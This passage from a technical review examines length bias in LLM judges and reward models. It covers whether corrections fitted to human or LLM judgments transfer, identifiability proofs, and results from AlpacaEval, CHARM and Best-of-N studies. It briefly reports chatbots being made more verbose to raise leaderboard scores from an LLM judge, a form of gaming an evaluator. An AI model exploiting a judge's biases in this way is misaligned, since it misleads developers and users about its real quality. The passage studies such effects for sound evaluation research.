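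Matching coefficients don't guarantee a good result either. In the linear version of the example, removing a length coefficient $a$ changes average quality by

$$-\frac{a\,\mathrm{Cov}(L, Q)}{\beta}.$$

The same correction therefore improves a policy whose longer responses tend to be worse and harms one whose longer responses tend to be better.

### Putting two judges on one scale

If the responses stay the same and the judge changes, the developer has to compare two sets of verdicts. Their raw length coefficients may be on different scales. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, a method for ranking chatbots with several LLM judges, give each judge $k$ its own sensitivity $\gamma_k$ to differences in quality. Apart from a term for favouring the judge's own model family, the probability that the judge prefers response A, which it sees first, is

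$$P_k(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\gamma_k\,(s_A - s_B) + p_k + \lambda_k\,\ell_{AB}\big).$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the scores of the chatbots that wrote the responses, $p_k$ is the judge's preference for the first position, and $\lambda_k$ is the weight the judge gives to the difference in length $\ell_{AB}$.

Doubling every score and halving every sensitivity leaves the predictions unchanged, so the data can't determine the scale. Liu and colleagues set it by fixing one judge's sensitivity at 1. A fair comparison between judges uses the ratio $\lambda_k/\gamma_k$, which is the amount of quality that affects the judge as much as one unit of length. If a human has a sensitivity of 1 and a length weight of 0.3, and an LLM judge has 2 and 0.6, both ratios are 0.3. Their corrections therefore match after rescaling, even though the LLM's raw length weight is twice the human's.

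A single scaling factor may not be enough. Xu, Tan and colleagues extend their judge-aware ranking framework to let a judge's sensitivity rise or fall with question length. If two judges differ in this respect, their scales could agree on short questions and diverge on long ones.

Position bias can also make raw coefficients misleading. Developers often show a judge each pair in both orders and average the results. Liu and colleagues prove that averaging removes the preference for one position but makes the judge look less sensitive to quality than it is. When two responses are close in quality, the fitted sensitivity is about $1 - D^2$ times its true value, where $D$ is how much more often the judge picks the first of two equally good responses than the second. A judge that picks the first one 90% of the time has $D = 0.8$, so its sensitivity appears to be 36% of its true value. The prediction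 held up on real LLM judges. For example, adding a position term raised Llama-4-Scout's fitted sensitivity from 0.36 to 0.67.

The formula adds length and quality together, so when two responses are close in quality, the length coefficient shrinks by the same factor as sensitivity. An LLM judge with a length weight of 1.0 and a strong position bias could have a measured length coefficient of 0.36, the same as a human with a length weight of 0.36 and no position bias. The ratio of length weight to sensitivity changes little.

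Human data may lack the information needed for rescaling. Lamparth and colleagues mention a set of expert annotations for which researchers estimated each annotator's scale and offset but didn't include them in the released labels, so anyone who trains on those labels can't recover the scales.

### Comparisons can't separate bias from quality

A common scale makes two coefficients comparable, but it doesn't show that either one measures bias. Xu and colleagues, who compared fifteen LLM judges on overviews of the Moon, prove that verdicts alone can't show this. In their model, each response $i$ has an unknown quality $\theta_i$ and a measured feature $x_i$, such as its length or whether it contains elaboration. The probability that the judge prefers response $a$, shown first, to response $b$ is

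$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma\big(\theta_a - \theta_b + c\,(x_a - x_b) + \kappa\big),$$

where $c$ is the bias toward the feature and $\kappa$ the preference for the first position. Now choose any number $\delta$, add $\delta x_i$ to the quality of every response, and reduce the bias to $c - \delta$. Inside the brackets, the difference in quality changes by $+\delta\,(x_a - x_b)$ and the bias term by $-\delta\,(x_a - x_b)$. The two changes cancel, and the position term stays as it was.

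Every predicted verdict is the same as before, so the comparisons determine only the response's apparent quality, $\theta_i + c\,x_i$, up to a constant. Any split of that sum into quality and bias fits the comparisons equally well.

For example, suppose three responses of 100, 200 and 400 tokens have apparent qualities of 1.0, 1.8 and 2.2. If the judge has no length bias, these are the true qualities, and the longest response is the best. If the bias is 0.5 points per 100 tokens, the true qualities are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2, and the longest response is the worst. In both cases, the model predicts that the judge will prefer the longest response to the 200-token one 60% of the time.

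More comparisons don't help, because each new one has the same symmetry. Xu and colleagues checked this on 48 sets of verdicts from real LLM judges. They fixed the bias at various values, refitted the qualities each time and measured how well the model fit the verdicts. The fit was equally good at every value, even in sets with 26 times as many comparisons. The position preference doesn't have this problem, because the judge sees the same pair in both orders.

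Xu and colleagues note that statisticians have long known about this kind of problem, which arises whenever each item has its own free parameter and a fixed characteristic. They object that developers estimate and report the biases of LLM judges as if the data had determined them. The proof doesn't depend on who the judge is, so it also applies to human votes.

Chatbot leaderboards' regressions yield a definite length coefficient because they assign one quality score to each chatbot instead of one to each response, and a chatbot's responses vary in length from prompt to prompt. But this approach assumes that a chatbot's longer responses are no better, relative to its competitors', than its shorter ones. If a chatbot writes more when it has more to say, the length coefficient will include some real quality.

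Other biases can be just as hard to isolate. Liu and colleagues describe a case with two model families in which changes in the chatbots' scores exactly offset changes in the judges' preference for their own family, so every prediction again stays the same.

### The assumption that fills the gap

A program that fits the formula will still return a single value for the bias. It does so because the fitting procedure includes a penalty on large parameter values, and the penalty picks one of the many equally good solutions. For the model of Xu and colleagues, the result is

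$$\hat c = \frac{N\,\mathrm{Cov}(\varphi, x)}{N\,\mathrm{Var}(x) + \tau^{-2}/\lambda}, \qquad \varphi_i = \theta_i + c\,x_i,$$

where $N$ is the number of responses, and $\lambda$ and $\tau^{-2}$ are the strengths of the penalties on quality and bias. With many responses, this is almost the ordinary regression slope of apparent quality on the feature. For the three responses above, the regression slope is 0.37 points per 100 tokens, and the formula with their default penalties gives 0.36.

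The estimate therefore rests on much the same assumption as Huang and colleagues' fitted curve, that true quality is unrelated to the feature. If longer responses are better, the estimated slope is $c + q$, where $q$ is the slope of quality on length. Subtracting the estimate then removes $q$ as well as $c$, which changes the error per unit of length from $+c$ to $-q$. The correction reduces the size of the error only if $q$ is smaller than $c$.

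Xu and colleagues used simulated judges to find the point at which correction starts to hurt. They measured how many of the best responses a ranking found, with and without the correction, while they raised the correlation between quality and the feature. The benefit shrank steadily and then became a loss. The turning point depended mainly on how biased the judge was:

| True bias of the judge | Correlation at which correction starts to hurt |
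|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.60 |

It also dropped to 0.22 with 15 responses to rank instead of 30. It stayed between 0.41 and 0.52 when the penalties, the spread of quality or the number of top responses changed. Xu and colleagues warn against using any of these figures as a threshold for new data, but real benchmarks also showed both gains and losses.

These results suggest that the same correction procedure can help one judge and harm another, even when a developer refits the correction for each. Suppose that quality and length have a correlation of 0.4, and that a human judge has a bias of 0.5 and an LLM judge a bias of 1. In the simulated setting, applying the procedure to the same responses would improve the LLM judge's ranking and worsen the human's. In another simulation, correcting a judge with no bias reduced the share of the best responses found from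 0.86 to 0.79, even though quality was unrelated to the feature.

### What a second judge can reveal

Comparisons can't measure one judge's bias, but they can show whether two judges differ. Suppose a human (H) and an LLM (M) judge the same responses and react to the same underlying quality, with the LLM's reaction $s$ times as strong. Their apparent scores are

$$\varphi_H = \theta + c_H\,x, \qquad \varphi_M = s\,\theta + c_M\,x.$$

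Solving the first equation for $\theta$ and substituting it into the second gives

$$\varphi_M = s\,\varphi_H + d\,x, \qquad d = c_M - s\,c_H.$$

The unknown quality cancels out of $d$. Moving weight between quality and bias changes $c_H$ and $c_M$ but not $d$, so the verdicts do determine $d$. If $d$ is zero, both judges trade the feature against quality at the same rate, and their fitted corrections match after rescaling, regardless of the true bias. For example, if $c_H = 0.2$, $s = 2$ and $c_M = 0.7$, then $d = 0.3$, so the LLM judge gives 0.3 points more per unit of length than the human judge does after rescaling.

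*Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a model of this form. It converts the LLM judge's probability for each possible rating into a score, then fits the human ratings to that score and a list of features. The method gives a confidence interval for the human–LLM difference on each feature and requires human labels for only a sample of the responses the LLM judged.

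Maia Polo and colleagues also argue that developers who want an LLM judge to agree with people should correct only the difference between their judgments. If human and LLM judges both give 0.5 points for a feature, removing the LLM judge's 0.5 makes them disagree. This advice takes human preferences as the standard, so if a human preference is a bias, the LLM judge will keep that bias.

Like a single length coefficient, the difference $d$ doesn't show which judge is at fault. If the LLM judge rewards length more than people do because it detects useful details that they skip, this violates the model's assumption that both judges react to the same quality. Their verdicts alone can't reveal the violation.

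Adding more judges helps only if they have different biases. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) proves that several raters can jointly reveal which factors are genuine, even if nobody has named the biases in advance. The proof requires that every rater use all the genuine factors and that no spurious factor influence every rater, along with technical assumptions such as rewards that are linear in the underlying factors. A bias that all the raters share looks like a genuine preference, so if people and LLM judges both overvalued neat formatting, it would look like part of quality.

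### Conditions for a match

A developer who has a reward model and both audit sets can compute the two coefficients and compare them. The conditions below help predict whether a correction will carry over to data the developer doesn't have yet, and explain any mismatch between the coefficients.

| Situation | Condition | Can a developer check it? |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model, two audit sets | No measured feature is a combination of the others in either set | Yes, from the responses alone |
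| One reward model, two audit sets | The average score follows a straight line in the features | Largely, by scoring responses across a wide range of lengths |
| One reward model, two audit sets | Unmeasured traits relate to the measured ones in the same way in both sets | Only for traits that the developer thinks to measure |
| Two judges, same responses | The coefficients come from the same formula and are on a common scale | Yes, with verdicts from both judges |
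| Two judges, same responses | The judges trade length against quality at the same rate ($d = 0$) | Yes, within a margin of error, if they react to the same quality |
| Two judges, same responses | The judges react to the same underlying quality | Not from their verdicts |
| Two reward models, one trained on each judge's labels | The models' scores depend on length in the same way, after rescaling | Yes, by scoring the same responses with both |

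The relationship does not have to be linear if the two audit sets contain the same mix of responses, because even a curved relationship then gives the same coefficient, apart from sampling error. A straight line over a narrow range of lengths is weak evidence that the relationship is linear at other lengths, since most curves look straight over a short stretch. Training can push a policy's responses beyond the lengths in either audit set, so the developer should test for curvature at those lengths too.

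The table omits the assumption that quality is unrelated to length, because two corrections can match without it. Whether they remove bias or quality depends on that assumption. Checking it requires information from outside the comparisons, such as trusted labels or responses designed for the purpose.

Coefficients estimated from real data will never match exactly, so a developer needs to know how large a gap is acceptable. The linear example of Lamparth and colleagues offers a rough guide. If two corrections to the same reward model differ by $\Delta g$ per unit of length, the resulting policies differ in their average level of any trait $t$ by about

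$$\frac{\Delta g\;\mathrm{Cov}(L, t)}{\beta},$$

ignoring the sign, where the covariance is over the starting policy's responses to the same prompt. Suppose length and quality are in standard deviations and have a correlation of 0.2. With $\beta = 1$, a gap of 0.2 between the coefficients then changes average quality by 0.04 standard deviations. For sycophancy, the developer can estimate the covariance by rating a sample of responses. For quality, the estimate again depends on trusted labels.

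## What happened when corrections fitted to one judge were checked against another?

Correcting an LLM judge or a reward model for length has often brought its ranking of chatbots closer to the human ranking. But such corrections have reduced agreement when the people or the LLM that produced the reference ranking also favoured longer responses. The evidence on transfer is indirect, because none of these studies fits one correction to human labels and another to LLM labels of the same pairs, then tests each correction against the other set of labels.

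Most studies correct a judge or reward model using its own verdicts or scores, and use a second judge only as a standard of comparison. They therefore test whether the procedure can be reused, not whether a fitted correction transfers. Two tests do use human data to correct a machine. Xu and colleagues corrected GPT-4o-mini with human labels, and *CHARM* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) adjusted reward models to match human votes.

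| Test | Source of the correction | Judge or model it corrects | Standard of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length-controlled AlpacaEval | GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts | GPT-4 Turbo | Human votes |
| Fixed length penalty | A constant from earlier work | Eight reward models | GPT-4's ranking and human votes |
| Local regression | Each reward model's own scores | The same eight reward models | GPT-4's ranking and human votes |
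| LLMBar | Human labels | GPT-4o-mini | Human labels of other pairs |
| SummEval | A judge's own verdicts | The same judge | Human scores |
| Nectar | A judge's own verdicts | The same judge | GPT-4's ranking |
| CHARM | Human votes | Five reward models | Human votes and benchmarks |

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval and human votes

Dubois and colleagues fitted their length correction to GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts and compared the resulting leaderboard with Chatbot Arena. Across the 38 chatbots on both leaderboards, the correction raised the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98, where 1 would mean an identical order. This means the typical gap (root mean square) between a chatbot's two ranks fell from about 3.8 places to about 2.2. The improvement fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07 in a bootstrap test). Two simpler length corrections reached correlations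 of 0.95 and 0.96.

The correlation also depends on which chatbots are compared. LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) reports 0.908 for length-controlled AlpacaEval on 20 top chatbots. That corresponds to a typical gap of about 2.5 places in a list roughly half as long. Top chatbots are closer in quality, so their order is harder to get right.

MT-Bench (0.913) and Arena-Hard (0.941), two LLM-judged benchmarks without a length correction, did at least as well on the same 20 chatbots. LMSYS developed both, and they use different prompts from AlpacaEval, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the correction. They show that an LLM judge can agree closely with human rankings without a length correction.

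AlpacaEval's history suggests why correcting for length helped. Its developers did not correct for length at first because people had shown biases similar to the LLM judge's in the data they analysed. Once the benchmark became a public leaderboard, chatbot developers could raise their scores by making their chatbots more verbose, in ways that Dubois and colleagues think would probably not have worked on people. The correction moved one openly available chatbot, whose responses averaged 2,521 characters, down eight places and moved the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which averaged 1,140, up 20.

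The improvement may therefore depend on which chatbots happened to be on the leaderboard. If few of them had exploited the judge's preference for length, the same correction might have improved agreement with human votes only slightly, or even reduced it.

Dubois and colleagues also asked chatbots to answer either concisely or in as much detail as possible. Before correction, GPT-4 Preview's win rate was 22.9% with the concise instruction and 64.3% with the detailed one. After correction, the rates were 41.9% and 51.6%. Nobody collected human votes on these versions, so the remaining gap of about ten points could be uncorrected bias, or the detailed answers could be better.

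GPT-4 and human voters also disagree for reasons other than length. Zhu and colleagues found that several reward models overrated a small chatbot, Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, relative to its standing in Chatbot Arena, and saw a similar pattern on the AlpacaEval leaderboard. The chatbots that the reward models overrated had undergone preference training, often with LLM-generated labels.

### Why agreement on rankings is weaker evidence

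Two judges can rank chatbots in the same order and still disagree about many individual responses. Suppose a human and an LLM judge each prefer chatbot A to chatbot B on 60 of 100 prompts. Both rank A first, but if their choices were otherwise unrelated, they would agree on only 52 prompts, and the lowest possible agreement is 20.

Dubois and colleagues report that GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large, used as judges, ranked five chatbots in the same order. But Mistral Large's win rate was 32.7% with GPT-4 as the judge, 28.2% with Claude 3 Opus and 45.5% with Mistral Large itself.

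A ranking of chatbots can also hide a judge's length bias. If all the chatbots write responses of about the same average length, a preference for longer responses helps each about equally and leaves the order unchanged. The judge may still pick the longer of two responses from the same chatbot nearly every time. Best-of-N also chooses among responses from the same model, as does reinforcement learning when it compares a policy's responses to one prompt.

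A high correlation between leaderboards is therefore good evidence that a corrected LLM judge can rank chatbots, but much weaker evidence that developers could train a reward model on the judge's corrected verdicts instead of human labels.

### Corrected reward models against GPT-4 and people

Huang and colleagues used eight reward models to rank the 184 chatbots on the AlpacaEval leaderboard. They fitted a local regression to each reward model's own scores and compared the corrected rankings with GPT-4's length-controlled ranking of all 184 chatbots. For the chatbots that also appeared in Chatbot Arena, they compared the corrected rankings with the human ranking there.

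The correction generally brought the reward models' rankings closer to both GPT-4's and humans'. After correction, the reward model FsfairX had a rank correlation of 0.975 with GPT-4's ranking and 0.951 with the August 2024 human ranking. The agreement with GPT-4 is less impressive than it looks, because GPT-4's ranking had already been corrected for length, so one of the main reasons the two could differ had been removed from both rankings.

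The choice of reward models also favoured the method, because Huang and colleagues started with ten highly rated ones and left out the two without severe length bias. In a separate RewardBench test of 33 reward models, local regression reduced accuracy for five, though by no more than about one point.

LMSYS had fitted a style correction to the human votes in Chatbot Arena, and Huang and colleagues compared their reward-model rankings with a version of the human ranking that had the effect of length removed. The corrected reward models usually matched this version better than they matched the ordinary human ranking. The corrections fitted to reward-model scores and to human votes therefore moved the rankings in compatible directions, though nobody applied either correction to the other's data.

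Human voters' preference for length seems fairly separate from their preference for formatting. Leaving lists, headers and bold text out of LMSYS's regression raised the length coefficient only from 0.249 to 0.267. Headers and bold text had coefficients of only 0.024 and 0.019 when length was included.

How far a chatbot moves depends on how its style differs from its competitors', as well as on what voters like, so the size of a coefficient doesn't determine the change in rank. Correcting for length alone moved Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 14th, while correcting for formatting alone moved it to 8th. Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 15th under either correction, and to 18th under both together. These estimates are observational, and LMSYS proposed randomised trials to find out how much length and markdown affect votes. Arena gives the same caution about its later control for emotional tone, since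 a positive tone may go along with better answers.

### What happened to a copied constant

Huang and colleagues applied the same penalty, 0.001 points per character, to every reward model, which is the closest these studies come to copying a coefficient from one judge to another. They measured the remaining effect of length by how much chatbots' win rates varied across concise, normal and detailed instructions. For the reward model Eurus-RM-7b, the variation was 37.8% with the fixed penalty and 11.8% with a correction fitted to its own scores. For GRM-llama3-8B-distill, the figures were much closer, at 12.1% and 9.0%.

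The length penalty's effect depended on the responses as well as the reward model. On RewardBench, 60% of pairs differed in length by less than 600 characters, compared with under 40% in the AlpacaEval data. A 600-character difference lowers the longer response's relative score by 0.6 points, so the same penalty constant had a larger effect on AlpacaEval. Adding the penalty before the local regression gave the best results on RewardBench but worked less well on AlpacaEval.

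This experiment transfers a constant between reward models and datasets, not between human and LLM judges, but differences in score scale and response length would cause the same problem in a transfer between judges.

Huang and colleagues also trained policies with corrected rewards. A reward model scored five responses to each of about 60,000 prompts. They paired the highest- and lowest-scoring responses for direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy on preference pairs without reinforcement learning. Correcting the rewards with local regression raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate by about 9.5 points for policies based on Llama-3-8B and about 7 points for policies based on Gemma-2-9B, compared with using uncorrected rewards.

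This is more relevant to reward-model training than a leaderboard correlation because it measures the resulting policy. But the evaluator was again GPT-4 with its own length correction, so the result shows agreement between two corrected automatic scorers. Scores on eight standard benchmarks give some independent support. With uncorrected rewards from FsfairX, the Gemma policy's average fell from 63.69 to 55.28. The fixed penalty and local regression both made this drop smaller.

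### Where correcting for length helped and where it hurt

Xu and colleagues tested length corrections on three existing datasets and got opposite results. On LLMBar, they had GPT-4o-mini judge 419 pairs in both orders. They fitted a regression that predicted the human label from the judge's preference and the differences in length and formatting, and measured its accuracy on pairs left out of the fitting.

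| LLMBar subset | Agreement with humans before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbor (misleading pairs) | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| Manual (misleading pairs) | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Natural | 0.94 | 0.93 |

The gains on misleading pairs are large, but the correction used human labels from the same benchmark. Human labels in the Neighbor subset favoured the longer response only 13% of the time, so a rule that always picked the shorter one, without consulting GPT-4o-mini, would be right about 87% of the time if few pairs tied on length. The corrected judge did no better. The result shows that human labels can help identify a misleading feature, but a correction learned from these pairs could easily fail on ordinary ones, where the longer response was better slightly more often than the shorter one.

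For the other two datasets, Xu and colleagues fitted the correction without reference labels, using the common assumption that quality is unrelated to length. SummEval contains machine-written summaries of articles with human quality scores. Over 20 articles, the judge found 52% of the best summaries before correction and 43% after. Longer summaries had higher human scores, so the correction removed something that people valued. Longer summaries may cover more of the article, but the raters could also have had a length bias.

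Nectar has seven answers to each prompt, ranked by GPT-4. After the correction, the share of GPT-4's top two answers that the judge identified fell from 0.58 to 0.52. This drop is weak evidence about human preferences, because GPT-4 itself rewards detail. If GPT-4 gives detail too much credit, the correction may have improved the judge while lowering its agreement with GPT-4.

A simple calculation helps reconcile these results with the improvement on AlpacaEval. Put an LLM judge's scores and a human's on a common scale. Suppose the LLM's scores rise by $m$ per unit of length, the human's rise by $h$, and the two judges otherwise agree. A correction that removes the LLM's whole length slope changes the difference between them from

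$$m - h \quad \text{to} \quad -h.$$

If both slopes are positive, the correction brings the LLM closer to the human only when the human slope $h$ is less than half the LLM slope $m$. With an LLM slope of 0.6, the difference between the slopes shrinks from 0.4 to 0.2 if the human slope is 0.2, but grows from 0.2 to 0.4 if the human slope is 0.4.

The AlpacaEval result would be expected if GPT-4 relied on length more than twice as much as human voters did for those chatbots. It doesn't require people to be indifferent to length, and the votes in Chatbot Arena suggest they were not. On SummEval, the human slope was apparently too large for full removal to help.

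### Adjusting reward models to human votes

Zhu and colleagues work in the opposite direction from AlpacaEval, using human data to correct reward models. Their method, CHARM, targets the overrating of particular chatbots and doesn't measure length. It starts with the Elo scores on Chatbot Arena, which are ratings computed from human votes. For an overrated chatbot O and a reference chatbot R, these imply an expected win rate of

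$$P(O) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(\mathrm{Elo}_R - \mathrm{Elo}_O)/400}}.$$

The reward model scores both chatbots' responses to 20,000 prompts. Zhu and colleagues then add the same number to all of O's scores, chosen so that O's average predicted win rate equals $P(O)$. Suppose the two chatbots have equal Elo scores, so $P(O)$ is 50%, but the reward model predicts that O will win 80% of the time. If O led by the same margin on every prompt, the method would subtract about 1.4 points from each of O's scores. After this adjustment, they label the higher-scoring response in each pair as the better one and train the reward model further on these new labels.

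The experiment used Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO as the overrated chatbot and GPT-4o-mini as the reference. Across five reward models, average accuracy on RM-Bench, a benchmark designed to test resistance to style biases, rose by 0.74 points. The extra training could explain some of that gain, but accuracy was still 0.64 points higher than for reward models trained on the same responses with unadjusted labels. The reward model that overrated the chatbot most gained 1.6 points, and the one that overrated it least lost 0.3.

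After correction, one reward model also predicted human-based win rates better for two chatbots that were not used to fit the correction. This suggests that a correction based on human votes can carry over to new responses, though two chatbots are a small sample.

However, chatbot-level votes are coarse, so the method lowers all of the overrated chatbot's scores by the same amount, even for responses that people would have preferred. The retrained model then fits the new labels using some difference between the two chatbots' responses, which could be length, formatting, tone or something else. Zhu and colleagues did not measure how the retraining changed the model's reliance on any of these. Elo scores also reflect voters' taste for longer responses unless the leaderboard controls for it, so matching them may preserve a length bias.

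### Reward models that already penalise length

Fein and colleagues used school mathematics questions to identify which reward models penalise length and would need the opposite of a standard correction. They measured how often each model scored a correct solution above a wrong one, first with the correct solution written concisely and then with a verbose rewrite of it. The table also gives the rank correlation between score and length on RewardBench2, a general benchmark of chatbot responses.

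| Reward model | Accuracy, concise solution | Accuracy, verbose solution | Score–length correlation on RewardBench2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 0.61 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 0.37 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 0.27 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 0.30 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 0.47 |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five models, has the familiar bias toward longer responses. The four newer models were less likely to identify a correct solution when it was wordy, with AllenAI-Llama-8B dropping 25 points. Yet all four gave higher scores to longer responses on RewardBench2.

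These results are compatible. Longer responses on a general benchmark may contain more useful material, whereas the verbose solutions mostly add explanation to an already complete answer. But a developer who fitted a length correction to RewardBench2 would find that scores rise with length for every model, and would subtract points from long responses. For the four newer models, this would make correct but wordy mathematics solutions even more likely to lose.

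A correction fitted to the mathematics questions has the reverse problem. When Fein and colleagues removed the verbosity direction they had found in those questions, AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy on verbose solutions rose from 56.2% to 75.5%, but the correlation between its scores and response length on RewardBench2 also rose, from 0.37 to 0.44. For DeBERTa, the same procedure reduced that correlation from 0.61 to 0.07. So the sign of a suitable correction can depend on the reward model and the kind of response, even without any difference between human and LLM judges.

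Fein and colleagues also tested Huang and colleagues' local regression in a Best-of-N setting, with 64 responses per prompt. They fitted it on one set of prompts and evaluated it on another. The table gives the average correlation between score and length among responses to the same prompt.

| Reward model | AlpacaEval, before | AlpacaEval, after | Mathematics, before | Mathematics, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
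| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.048 | +0.297 | +0.015 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | +0.030 | +0.146 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | +0.022 | +0.112 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | −0.005 | +0.134 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | −0.024 | +0.074 |

With all the AlpacaEval prompts pooled, the correction reduced the average size of the correlation from 0.316 to 0.037, but within prompts it worked well only for DeBERTa. It turned the three Skywork models' preference for longer responses into a preference for shorter ones and strengthened AllenAI-Llama-8B's preference for shorter ones.

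On the mathematics questions, the correction instead pushed the four newer models toward longer solutions. This may be because harder questions have longer solutions and lower scores, so length would appear to lower scores in the pooled data, and the correction would reverse that apparent penalty. The average accuracy of the selected solutions fell from 62.1% to 61.2%.

Removing the verbosity direction did better on this test, reducing the average size of the within-prompt correlation with length to about 0.04 on AlpacaEval and 0.01 on mathematics. For AlpacaEval, Fein and colleagues found new directions using AlpacaEval responses instead of reusing the one from the mathematics questions. However, a near-zero correlation did not guarantee better selections. The correlation for AllenAI-Llama-8B moved from −0.061 to −0.011, but the responses it then selected won only 46.2% of length-controlled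 comparisons with its original choices.

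## How can one test whether two corrections are interchangeable?

To test whether two corrections are interchangeable, a developer applies each to the same reward model, uses each corrected model to select responses or train a policy, and checks that the results differ by less than a margin chosen in advance. Comparing the corrections on a fixed set of response pairs takes much less work, but two corrections can perform equally well on those pairs and still produce policies that differ in quality, length or sycophancy. The full test requires so many labels that refitting the correction is often better.

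### Why equal scores on fixed pairs are not enough

Benchmarks usually report ranking accuracy, which is how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. Ranking accuracy ignores the size of the gap between the scores, which matters in training. If one corrected reward model scores the better response 0.5 points higher and another scores it 1.0 points higher, both rank the pair correctly, but training with the second model favours the better response more strongly.

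A length correction can change the gaps in this way, because subtracting a length term also changes the spread of the scores. In one example from Lamparth and colleagues, the length term had partly cancelled out the other features, so subtracting it raised the standard deviation of the scores from 1.12 to 1.41. The policy then changes as if the developer had also lowered $\beta$ by about a fifth.

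A length audit can also mislead if it pools responses to different prompts. In the Best-of-N test of Huang and colleagues' local regression, the pooled correlation between score and length almost vanished on AlpacaEval, but Lamparth and colleagues report that the average size of the within-prompt correlation rose from 0.103 to 0.116.

The table shows how good the selected responses were. A win rate of 50% means the model's choices on AlpacaEval were equally good before and after correction.

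| Reward model | Win rate against original choices | Mathematics accuracy, before | Mathematics accuracy, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 50.4% | 32.8% | 32.3% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 48.7% | 71.5% | 67.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 50.1% | 68.3% | 68.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 48.2% | 71.9% | 71.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 51.2% | 65.8% | 66.2% |

Two models' choices became significantly worse on AlpacaEval and two became significantly better. All the win rates are within two points of 50%. Lamparth and colleagues caution that this length-controlled win rate can shift when a correction changes the length of the chosen responses. The 3.6-point fall in AllenAI-Llama-8B's mathematics accuracy doesn't have that problem, because the questions have known answers.

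### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

Reinforcement learning can produce larger side effects. Lamparth and colleagues trained a model four times with each length penalty (0, 4 and 8 points per 100 tokens). Besides the sycophancy test described earlier, they gave the resulting models multiple-choice questions from MMLU and short factual questions from TriviaQA. For each TriviaQA question, the model also stated the probability that its answer was right. The ranges are 95% intervals.

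| Measure | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% (53 to 58) | 52% (47 to 57) | 41% (29 to 52) |
| Average stated confidence | 80% (78 to 82) | 82% (80 to 83) | 84% (82 to 85) |

With the larger penalty, the model answered fewer factual questions correctly and was slightly more confident in its answers. Its confidence also predicted less accurately which answers were right. Training without the penalty had none of these effects, so the penalty caused them. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have missed them and called the larger penalty a success.

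The gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 24 to 43 points, and the fall in accuracy accounted for 15 of the 19 added points. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging, which reward models already tend to score low. They did not test this explanation directly or measure whether the model refused to answer more often. The experiment covers one reward model, one starting model and one set of training prompts.

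The two penalties are both length corrections and differ only in size. Replacing the smaller with the larger lowered TriviaQA accuracy by 11 points on average, but the intervals overlap, so the true difference is uncertain. A developer who copies a coefficient from another judge could make a similar change without noticing.

### What a fixed audit set can't certify

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed from a fixed audit set can certify that a correction will improve a policy. This holds even if the score uses the true quality of every response in the set.

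The proof is an example in which the audit results are identical but the resulting policies differ. The reward is the sum of length $L$, a second unwanted feature $U$ and true quality $Q$, and the correction removes $L$. In the audit set, $L$, $U$ and $Q$ are uncorrelated. Four starting policies differ only in how $L$ correlates with $U$ and $Q$ among their own responses. The table shows the results of the proof's formulas with $\beta = 1$, in standard deviations.

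| Correlation of length with $U$ | Correlation of length with quality | Change in $U$ | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

The correction improves quality for the first two policies and lowers it for the others. The audit set, the reward model and the correction are the same in every row, so any score based on them is the same too.

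The example also shows why an audit can't show whether two corrections are interchangeable. Replacing the full correction with one that removes only 0.8 of the length term would lower quality by 0.1 in the first row and raise it by 0.1 in the last. A developer can skip the test only if the two corrected reward models give every response the same score, apart from a constant for each prompt, because they then produce the same policy.

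The theorem depends on the audit responses differing from those of the starting policy. If the audit set consists of the starting policy's own responses and the developer knows $\beta$, the developer can estimate what the trained policy will do by weighting each response by $e^{r/\beta}$. The estimate becomes unreliable when training favours responses that the starting policy rarely writes.

Audit scores can still be useful predictors despite the theorem. Lamparth and colleagues cite Wen and colleagues, who trained ten reward models with different amounts of label noise. The models' ranking accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with Best-of-N results and 0.61 with reinforcement learning results. These correlations are high enough to justify discarding a poor reward model, but not to show that two corrections are equivalent.

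According to a companion theorem, a developer can classify the outcome by measuring quality and every other unwanted feature on the policies' own responses. The theorem follows almost directly from how Lamparth and colleagues define the outcomes, and it covers only measured features. Published studies rarely make even these measurements. Of the 30 studies of bias corrections they surveyed, 12 reported better policies with no sign of a loss in quality, but none of these 12 tracked a stated list of other features.

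### Fitting both corrections to the same pairs

The test begins with prompts like those the policy will face and responses from the models the developer plans to train. Human raters and the LLM judge label the same pairs of responses. Half of the human raters see each pair in one order and half see it in the other, while the LLM judge sees both orders. Any difference between the two sets of labels then comes from the judges rather than the responses.

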